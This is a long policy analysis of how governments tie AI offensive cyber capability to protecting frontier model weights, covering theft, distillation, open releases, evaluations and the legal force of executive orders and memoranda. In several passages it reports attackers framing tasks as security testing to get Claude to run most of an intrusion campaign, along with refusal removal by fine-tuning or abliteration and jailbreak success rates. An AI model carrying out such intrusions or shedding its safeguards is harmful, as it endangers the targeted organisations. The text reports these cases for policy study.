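# How governments cite AI cyber capability as a reason to protect frontier model weights

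## Model weights, cyber capability and the documents that connect them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run and change the model. Since 2023 the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and several allies have warned that advanced AI models may help people carry out cyberattacks. They have also told developers, sometimes firmly and sometimes only as advice, to guard weights against theft. The risk of cyberattacks is the reason for this guidance in some documents but not in others.

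### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Training on many examples sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves, as NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, explains in its July 2024 report on open weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, take up terabytes.

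Training a frontier model costs far more than running it. RAND cited 2024 figures of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with a running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training, data collection and research, and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the fixed layout into which the weights fit. A terabyte-sized model requires server hardware rather than a laptop. RAND judged the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because an engineer can remember it and a thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

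That comparison helps explain why so much policy focuses on weights. They are stored as a single large file, and most people who use a model never need to read all of it. Know-how is much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that research techniques are held in code, messages and people's memories, and that a short conversation can reveal some of them.

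A stolen copy also lacks most of the developer's safeguards. According to the think tank CNAS (2024), a company that offers its model through a website or an API (a channel through which other programs send requests and receive answers) can filter harmful queries, restrict outputs, monitor for misuse and revoke access. These safeguards run on the company's own machines, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and a stolen copy keeps that training because it is part of the weights. But the holder can remove it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. NTIA notes that such changes typically take far less skill and computing power than training a new model. RAND concluded that someone with the weights could abuse the model "without restrictions or monitoring".

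### How theft differs from other ways of getting at a model

In an open release, the developer chooses to give out the same file that a thief would steal. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are widely available, typically through public release. The developer loses control of the weights as completely as it would through theft. NTIA gives the example of Mistral AI, a French company that released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party can switch off. A spy agency that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself, whereas criminals, hospitals and students can all download openly released weights. RAND left openly released models out of its study because guarding one copy of a file is pointless when the file is public.

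Theft can also make model weights permanently public. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

Securing model weights more tightly does not prevent misuse of a paid service, because the people misusing it never hold the weights. They open an account and word their requests to get past the model's refusals, which is known as jailbreaking. This works often enough to be a real problem, and NTIA adds that customers can weaken some closed models by fine-tuning them through the developer's API. But every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer has a chance to notice the pattern, tighten a filter and close the account.

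They also don't stop distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's outputs. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense? (2026)* traces the method to 2015 work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues and describes a "student" model that learns to match the capabilities of a stronger "teacher". A person sends a service thousands of prompts, saves the answers and uses the pairs as training data. *DistillGuard (2026)* describes an early case from 2023, when Rohan Taori and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model, on 52,000 instruction-and-answer pairs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and produced a model that followed instructions about as well as its teacher. Following instructions is much easier than breaking into a network, so the example doesn't show how much of a frontier model's skill would carry over.

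Distillation produces a student model with its own weights without copying the teacher's, but the student may lack the teacher's safeguards. In an April 2026 memorandum reported by ASIS International, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that distillation lets foreign actors strip out security protocols and make products that appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

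The policy debate is mostly about frontier models, because the theft of a weak model would concern few people besides its owner. RAND defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development. The 2024 White House memorandum uses a slightly looser definition, which includes general-purpose systems near the cutting edge on public benchmarks or similar assessments. Both definitions rank models relative to others, and neither mentions cyberattacks. A frontier model from 2023 has long since been surpassed, but it can still do everything it could do then.

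### Offensive cyber capability

Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to help find and exploit software flaws or carry out attacks on computer systems. Suppose a hospital's website lets patients upload documents, and the programmer set aside memory for a file name of 256 characters but forgot to check the length. An attacker who reads the code or feeds the site odd inputs can discover that a longer name overwrites neighbouring memory. At this point the attacker can do little more than crash the site. To write an exploit, the attacker has to work out which extra characters will make the server run the attacker's commands instead of crashing.

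The attacker now controls one web server, which may hold nothing of value itself but stores a password for the backup system. The backup system holds an administrator's login, which opens the patient records. Professionals call this chaining, where each step gives just enough access for the next. A model that can spot the missing length check is useful to an attacker, but one that can get from the upload form to the patient records without help has a different capability. A statement that "AI has cyber capability" could refer to either.

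The hospital's own security staff would also begin by looking for the flaw, but would then fix it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, describes AI agents that identify previously unknown vulnerabilities, and reports that Google's Big Sleep agent foiled efforts to exploit one in 2025. It also warns that tools for detecting vulnerabilities may help attackers find and exploit them. So evidence that models can find flaws for defenders is also evidence that they can find them for attackers. AI agents have also carried out the later steps of an attack. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a wave of autonomous breaches, including one in July 2026 in which a large number of AI agents accessed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without authorisation.

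### What each kind of document can make a developer do

A statute binds developers directly, and only the legislature can change it. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI. In Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), lawyers from Cravath counted more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 state legislatures by July 2026 and named Colorado, California, New York and Texas as states that had enacted risk-based rules. The European Union's AI Act is officially a "regulation", but it binds developers directly, as a statute does.

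In the United States, a regulation is a rule that an agency writes under authority granted by a statute. Like a statute, it binds companies, but the agency can withdraw it without asking Congress. Export controls work this way, and they also allow the government to single out one company. In June 2026 the government directed the AI developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could not verify nationality in real time, and it cut off every user's access to them on 12 June. According to Slaughter and May, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, although limits on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States.

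An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. Executive Order 14409, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mostly sets deadlines for cabinet secretaries and agency heads. It treats developers as participants in a voluntary framework, and section 3(c) rules out reading it as authorising mandatory licensing. Even the "Binding Operational Directives" it calls for concern the government's own civilian systems. A president can bind companies by order when Congress has already granted the power. President Biden did so when he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply, to demand reports from some developers. However, the next president can cancel such an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that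 Biden signed his on 30 October 2023 and that President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

A national security memorandum is much like an executive order, except that it goes mainly to defence and intelligence agencies and may have a classified annex. Neither Biden's memorandum of October 2024 nor its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), creates rights that anyone can enforce in court. NSPM-11 can still affect developers that sell to those agencies, because in it President Trump told the agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. It has no comparable consequence for developers without such contracts.

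Memoranda from White House offices rank below orders and regulations. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) identifies Kratsios's memorandum on distillation as NSTM-4, which he addressed to the heads of departments and agencies. The Next Web (2026) describes it as a policy statement without the force of an order or regulation.

Developers can ignore agency guidance without being fined, though a customer may make the same recommendations binding by copying them into a contract. In a threat assessment, an intelligence or cyber agency describes what it thinks attackers can do now or will soon be able to do, and leaves the response to others. Strategies and policy reports announce what a government intends or what an agency recommends. NTIA (2024), for instance, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not mandate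 restrictions on them. A strategy usually needs some other instrument to take effect. The White House released America's AI Action Plan in July 2025 alongside executive orders on exports, data-centre permits and federal procurement, according to New Space Economy's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Promote Advanced AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

Executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement, on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations among the accord's promises. Baker Botts found no formal enforcement mechanism in it, though Trump called it "morally binding". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but a company that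 signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act, which is mandatory.

It is debatable how voluntary these arrangements are in practice. The Congressional Research Service describes the June 2026 order as stopping short of formal licensing, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner noted in mid-October that the administration had still not published its framework, which makes the question hard to settle from outside. Voluntary commitments can also gradually become duties. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) observes that commitments like the Accord can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, including for companies that never signed. A developer thinking of declining a voluntary review would probably also remember that the directive to Anthropic came within ten days of an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing.

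### The main documents, October 2023 to December 2026

RAND's study is the one entry below from outside government. The last column gives the position at the end of 2026.

| Date | Document | Issuer | Legal force over developers | Still in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Oct 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | President Biden | Reporting duty for some developers; otherwise bound agencies | No, ended 20 Jan 2025 |
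| Jan 2024 | *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* | UK National Cyber Security Centre | None (threat assessment) | Never binding |
| Apr 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | US National Security Agency with US and allied cyber agencies | None (guidance) | Never binding |
| May 2024 | *Securing AI Model Weights* | RAND | None (research) | Never binding |
| 30 Jul 2024 | Report on open-weight models | NTIA | None (recommendations) | Never binding |
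| Aug 2024 (entry into force) | AI Act | European Union | Binding law | Yes |
| 24 Oct 2024 | National Security Memorandum 25 | White House | Bound agencies only | No, ended 5 Jun 2026 |
| Jan 2025 | Framework for AI Diffusion, an export rule | US Commerce Department | Binding regulation | No enforcement since May 2025, when Commerce announced its repeal |
| Jan 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | President Trump | Binds agencies only | Yes |
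| May 2025 | *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* | UK National Cyber Security Centre | None (threat assessment) | Never binding |
| Jul 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Commission | Voluntary, with a link to the AI Act | Yes, for signatories |
| Jul 2025 | America's AI Action Plan | White House | None (strategy) | Never binding |
| Sep 2025 | Senate Bill 53 | State of California | Binding statute | Yes, since Jan 2026 |
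| 23 Apr 2026 | Memorandum NSTM-4 on distillation | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | None (policy statement to agencies) | Never binding on developers |
| 2 Jun 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | President Trump | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers | Yes |
| 5 Jun 2026 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | White House | Binds agencies; reaches contractors | Yes |
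| Jun 2026 | Export-control directive to Anthropic | US government | Binding on one company | Lifted 30 Jun 2026, except for some limits on Mythos abroad |
| 29 Sep 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | White House and six companies | Voluntary | Yes, for signatories |

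## The argument from cyber capability to protecting weights

Anyone who wants governments to guard model weights because of the risk of cyberattacks has to accept five premises:

1. The model gives attackers substantial help.
2. Holding the weights gives an attacker more than using the model as a customer.
3. Capable actors will try to steal the weights, and they could succeed.
4. Protection would deny them the capability for long enough to matter.
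5. Developers will not protect the weights enough unprompted, so government should act.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. For example, there is no cyber reason to protect a model's weights if the model can't help attackers, and protecting them achieves little if attackers can download an equally good model.

### How much help attackers get

In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. It concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a major advance in that skill.

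Attackers have also used models on real targets. In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign aimed at 30 organisations, including technology and financial companies and government agencies, and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to the Polish news report *Chiny przeszły do ofensywy. Używają w tym celu sztucznej inteligencji* (Telepolis), a person chose each target. Anthropic's Claude model then scouted it, scanned for weaknesses, prepared the break-in and searched for useful data, working alone 80 to 90% of the time.

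Much of the other evidence comes from simulated networks, which are easier to attack than well-defended real ones. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) acknowledge this in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The network they used, The Last Ones, has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route its builders deliberately included. A sceptic can add that skilled attackers were already effective without the model, so what matters is the marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to their existing tools.

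UK AISI has since addressed part of the objection by testing models on a hardened network with no planted route. Two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), though their safeguards were off and no human defenders were on duty. The premise is therefore fairly strong for the best models of late 2026. It was much weaker when governments first relied on it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* places the models of 2023 at apprentice level on cyber tasks, so a government that cited cyber capability that year was mostly forecasting.

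### What the weights add to a customer's access

A developer can cut off a customer's access to its models. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 lasted 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), but nobody could have shut down a stolen copy.

Someone who has a copy of a model's weights can also remove its refusals. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, using a technique called abliteration. The altered model refused less and still performed most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

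The group behind the November 2025 campaign never had Claude's weights. Its members presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing for a client and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless individually. If attackers can do this as customers, stealing the weights may add little to what they can do.

Distillation raises a similar doubt, and it worried governments enough to prompt an advisory in September 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, might be an illegal distillation of two American models. The article gives no proof, and Z.ai did not comment. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM 5.1, an earlier Z.ai model allegedly distilled from Anthropic's Opus 4.6, did better than Opus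 4.6 on a private test of ten break-in scenarios. One scenario reproduced an account takeover at a major American bank. A spy agency that can get a distilled model as good as the original has less reason to steal the original's weights.

Neither objection defeats the premise. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that simple jailbreaking techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and a state-backed team would not stop at simple techniques. Still, the comparison suggests that good safeguards on a hosted model take attackers real effort to bypass. Such safeguards also make the weights more valuable to a thief, because someone who has the weights can avoid the safeguards.

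The evidence on distillation is mixed. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any command on the target. The leading models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If so, a distilled model can look close to the original overall and still lack the skill that matters most to an attacker, whereas someone who steals the original's weights gets all of its capabilities.

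### Whether anyone would steal them

This step of the argument has the least public evidence. RAND counted leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models, which show that weights can get out, but a leak is weaker evidence than a documented break-in by a foreign intelligence service. The motive is easier to see, since a thief avoids the cost of training.

A state might reasonably decide not to steal a leading developer's weights. Breaking in risks exposure and may use up intrusion methods that would be more useful against a defence ministry. If the state can wait half a year, it can download a comparable model for free.

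However, an agency that wants to attack before its targets have fixed their software can't wait for a comparable free model. Successful thieves also have strong reasons to keep quiet, so outsiders can infer very little about the number of thefts from the lack of public cases.

UK AISI's hardened network gives some indication of whether a thief could succeed. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the models' task was to take control of the research systems. The faster of the two models did so at a median cost of $168. The result doesn't carry over directly to a real AI developer, which has security staff and cloud systems that the simulation lacked, but it suggests that models are making this kind of intrusion cheaper, including intrusion into the companies that build them.

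### How far behind open-weight models are

Protecting weights is worth most if attackers can't get the same capability elsewhere. In July 2026 UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first measurement of how long open-weight models take to match frontier models. It gave models 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

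UK AISI also ran both models on The Last Ones, a network where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. UK AISI's headline figure of "4 to 7 months" therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks. It had previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

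Other estimates are similar. The safety research firm Lyptus Research put the lag on offensive cyber tasks at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. CAISI (2026) placed V4-Pro about eight months behind, but that figure is for general capability.

UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its results how soon open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Weeks later, in August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When Anthropic ran ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On this benchmark, an open-weight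 model had roughly matched Mythos Preview in about four months.

By then the leading models had improved again. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, non-identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The US government estimates that GLM-5.3 trails the leading American systems by around four months, according to the same report.

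Critics of tight controls can use these figures to argue that protection achieves too little. An article in Lawfare notes that Kimi 2.5 appeared only about two months after Opus 4.5 and was already competitive on structured security tasks, though it was weaker at finding and exploiting new flaws. Many attackers may not need the best model. CyberScoop reports that the security company XBOW found that cheaper mid-range models still perform very strongly at many hacking tasks. In UK AISI's tests, a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro. Protecting frontier weights doesn't stop attackers for whom the cheaper model is good enough. It can only delay attacks that need the better one, and the value of that delay depends on how defenders use it.

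### What a thief gains, and what defenders can patch

A thief who steals a model's weights has a capability that most other attackers lack until an open-weight model of equal cyber skill appears, so each month that security delays the theft shortens that advantage by a month. Suppose a developer releases a model to selected defenders on 1 April, and an open-weight model matches its cyber skill between 1 August and 1 November. A thief who copies the weights on release day has the advantage for four to seven months, while one who copies them on 1 July has it for one to four months.

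| Open-weight lag | Thief's lead if the theft happens at release | Thief's lead if it happens three months later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 7 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10 months (the top of UK AISI's range for 2025) | 10 months | 7 months |

If a frontier model's capability becomes public after four months, security that delays theft by three months removes three-quarters of the thief's lead, compared with less than a third if the capability becomes public after ten months. But when the capability becomes public sooner, even perfect security achieves less, because it can keep the capability from a thief only until then.

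Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners, gives some idea of what defenders could do in that time. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that in the programme's first month, Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them high-severity or critical. Across about 50 partners, the model flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws.

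A thief with the weights on 1 April could have searched the same software and found many of the same flaws before any were fixed. By 1 July, the thief would be searching a version of Firefox without those 271 flaws. This protects defenders only partly, because some flagged flaws may remain unfixed, fixes protect only the people who install them, and the stolen model may find flaws that defenders missed.

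The example understates the thief's advantage, because weights can be stolen before anyone outside the company can use the model. The June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A theft at the start of that period would give the thief a lead of five to eight months and a head start over every defender outside the government and the company. Restricting who may use a model therefore gives defenders a head start only if the weights are secure from the day training ends.

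When an open-weight model catches up and the window ends, defenders outside the developer's chosen circle get the capability too. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that Tenzai, a cybersecurity company, used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in live networks. Experts he cites expect more attacks soon and better defences eventually.

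### Why government should be the one to act

A developer has a reason to guard its weights because theft would cost it money. But most of the harm from a cyberattack with a stolen model would fall on hospitals, banks and other victims who have no say in the developer's security budget. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, criticizes the current practice of letting companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the government must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to private business decisions.

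Developers have sometimes been cautious without being ordered to. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber, both before the June order. Z.ai also held its weights back for two weeks. Government action has drawbacks too. The 18-day shutdown in June took two models away from every customer, including any who were using them for defence. In *Locked Down*, Leicht raises the larger concern that the state will use real security risks to concentrate control of frontier AI in intelligence agencies or among political appointees.

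The voluntary restrictions are weaker evidence than they look, because they concern which customers may use a model. A company can vet its customers carefully and still store its weights where a determined spy could reach them. Leicht's worry is harder to answer, but he accepts that the security risks are real and doesn't conclude that governments should stay out. He asks for solutions that distribute some power as well as concentrating it. The premise therefore supports some government role, but it doesn't settle whether governments should share intelligence about spies, set a standard or issue orders.

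### Two other reasons to protect weights

A government can also call for protecting weights for reasons other than cyberattacks. One is to keep an economic and technological lead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to have more time to manage AI's risks and partly to gain leverage in negotiations. Another is to prevent chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. UK AISI's trends report finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. In April 2026, OpenAI restricted access to GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, over biosecurity concerns.

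All three arguments support securing model weights, but they apply to different models. The biological argument for protecting GPT-Rosalind would be just as strong even if the model were useless for breaking into networks. The argument from a national lead applies to any model that rivals would want, even one that would be harmless no matter who had it. On that argument, distillation can be nearly as damaging as theft, because a rival can use it to gain most of the model's capability and close most of the gap.

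The reasons also differ in how long protection stays useful. For the cyber argument, a few months of protection can help a lot, because Mozilla can repair its browser in that time. Nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen in the same way, so the biological case for keeping weights secret weakens more slowly. A government that cares about its lead needs protection only while the model is ahead of its rivals.

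### How to tell whether a policy text makes the cyber argument

Policy documents often mention cyberattacks and weight security within a few lines of each other, and it is easy to supply a connection that the drafter never made. Take an invented sentence:

> Because advanced models can help attackers break into computer networks, developers must protect the weights of those models against theft.

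Here the drafter uses the word "because" to present cyber capability as the reason for the demand, and gives no other reason.

Suppose the drafter had written, "Developers of models with advanced cyber capabilities must protect the weights against theft." This implies, but does not state, that cyber capability is the reason to protect the weights. The drafter might have limited the requirement to these models for a different reason, such as keeping them away from commercial rivals.

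A third version places the two subjects side by side without linking them: "Advanced models may make cyberattacks easier. Developers should protect model weights against theft." Without the first sentence, the demand would still apply to the same developers for the same unstated reason. Deleting the cyber words is a useful test in general. If the demand no longer has a stated reason, the drafter stated the link. If the deletion only changes which models the demand covers, the drafter implied the link.

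Documents often list several dangers together. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, for example, names biological weapons and devastating cyberattacks in the same sentence. Cyber capability is then one of several reasons to protect the weights, and the demand for protection would probably remain without it. Documents also often use "cyber" to refer to attacks on the developer, as in "Developers must protect model weights against cyberattacks." That requirement would make just as much sense for a model with no cyber capability.

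## Dual-use foundation models: the 2023 US order and the 2024 report on open weights

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required some developers to tell the US government how they protected their model weights. It also commissioned a study of models whose weights anyone can download. Both provisions use the term "dual-use foundation model", so its definition determines which models they cover.

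### The definition and its cyber clause

Section 3(k) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and useful in a wide range of contexts. It generally uses self-supervision, learning by predicting parts of its training data, such as the next word, instead of relying on labels that people supply. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, which is roughly the number of its weights. It also performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so.

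The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, evading human control through deception, and "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" against many kinds of target by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws.

That description is fairly demanding. A model that writes convincing phishing emails helps attackers but neither discovers nor exploits software flaws. A model that finds the missing length check on a hospital's website, but leaves a person to write the exploit, does only half of what the clause describes. However, "such as" introduces the examples, so officials could also have counted other kinds of cyber help as a serious risk.

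The definition also covers models that come with safeguards against misuse. This makes sense if the concern is what someone could do with the weights, since anyone who holds them can remove the safeguards. The definition doesn't give this reason, but section 4.6, on openly available weights, lists the removal of safeguards as a security risk.

### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to do so. The reports had to cover:

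- training activities and plans, including the physical and digital security that protected the training process from sophisticated threats;
- who owned the weights, who possessed them, and which physical and cybersecurity measures protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

Ownership and possession of model weights can differ. If a developer stores its weights on a cloud company's machines, a thief could copy them without breaking into the developer's own systems.

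The federal standards agency, NIST, was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run related to biological weapons, finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Because this covered only tests that companies had run, a company that had never tested its model's hacking ability had no cyber results to report.

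Under section 4.2(a), developers had to describe their security measures, but the order set no minimum standard for them. A developer that kept its weights on a server every employee could read, with no record of who copied them, would have complied by reporting this accurately. The order also asked NIST for guidelines on developing AI securely, but these were meant to promote consensus standards in industry, and the order did not make following them a condition of training or selling a model.

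Disclosure could still have improved security. Officials could have learned which developers were easy targets and warned them, and a company that has to describe its security to the government has some reason to improve it first. But Commerce's rules keep such submissions confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any company changed its practices.

### The threshold of 10^26 operations

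The order left Commerce to set the technical criteria for the reporting duty. Until it did so, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

Owners also had to report computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the model threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs would take longer because they fall short of full speed.

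A computing threshold is practical because a company knows roughly how much computing power it plans to use, whereas nobody can test the hacking ability of a model that doesn't exist yet. But cyber capability had no bearing on who reported under the default. A model above 10^26 operations counted even if it couldn't find a single software flaw, while a smaller model trained on exploit code did not, however good it was at breaking into networks. The drafters provided for small, dangerous biology models but not for small, dangerous hacking models.

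Section 4.2(c), which concerns cloud computing, uses the same number. In it, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". He relied on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that dated from 2015. Cyber capability is plainly the reason for this requirement, but it only identifies foreign customers and does not protect weights from theft.

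Cyber capability is much more loosely linked to the reports on weight security, because the only link is the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which includes cyber capability as an example. Without that example, companies would still have had to report how they protected their weights, and the weapons and loss-of-control examples would still have been reasons to require those reports.

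### The Defense Production Act and the proposed rule

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president collect information on whether US industry can support the national defence. That legal basis shaped the official reasons for the duty. Section 4.2(a) of the order opens with a concern about supply, stating the aim of ensuring "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

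On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. On 11 September, it proposed a lasting rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would report each quarter on their activities that quarter and their plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the conditions could stop reporting only after filing seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. Companies would also have to answer the bureau's questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

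BIS justified asking about developers' cybersecurity mainly on grounds of reliability. Hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model, and the armed forces can't depend on a model that an enemy can tamper with. Officials wanted the details to judge which models were secure enough to build into defence products. This argument barely applies to theft, since copying a model's weights doesn't make the original less reliable.

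BIS raised theft later in the notice, when it discussed the possibility that foreign adversaries or non-state actors would use the models to threaten national defence. It asked for red-team results, including results on finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, partly to ensure that "adequate safeguards are in place to prevent the theft or misuse" of the models. This is the closest that the order or the proposed rule comes to arguing that weights need protection because of a model's cyber capability. If a test showed that a model could write exploits, the government would learn of it and officials would check that the model was protected from theft. But the same passage also covers biological weapons and self-replication, and the proposed rule still relies on reports to the government.

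The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. In mid-November, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as not finalised. President Trump cancelled the underlying order in January 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule, so the quarterly system seems never to have started. That leaves the January 2024 survey as the main result of the reporting duty.

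### NTIA's marginal-risk test

Section 4.6 of the order asked Commerce for a report on the risks and benefits of dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. NTIA received 332 public comments and published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024), in July 2024.

The report assesses marginal risk, and NTIA counts a risk of open weights as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

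1. The risk is greater when a model's weights are open than when they are closed.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the definition.
3. Future open-weight models would add it on top of the risk from those already released.

Phishing shows how the conditions work. If a closed chatbot writes phishing emails for anyone who words the request innocently, open weights add little. If criminals already have good templates, neither kind of model adds much. And if a released model already writes excellent phishing emails, restricting the next one won't remove the old one, which is why NTIA included the third condition.

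NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. It also warned that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to release another.

### What open weights add for attackers and defenders

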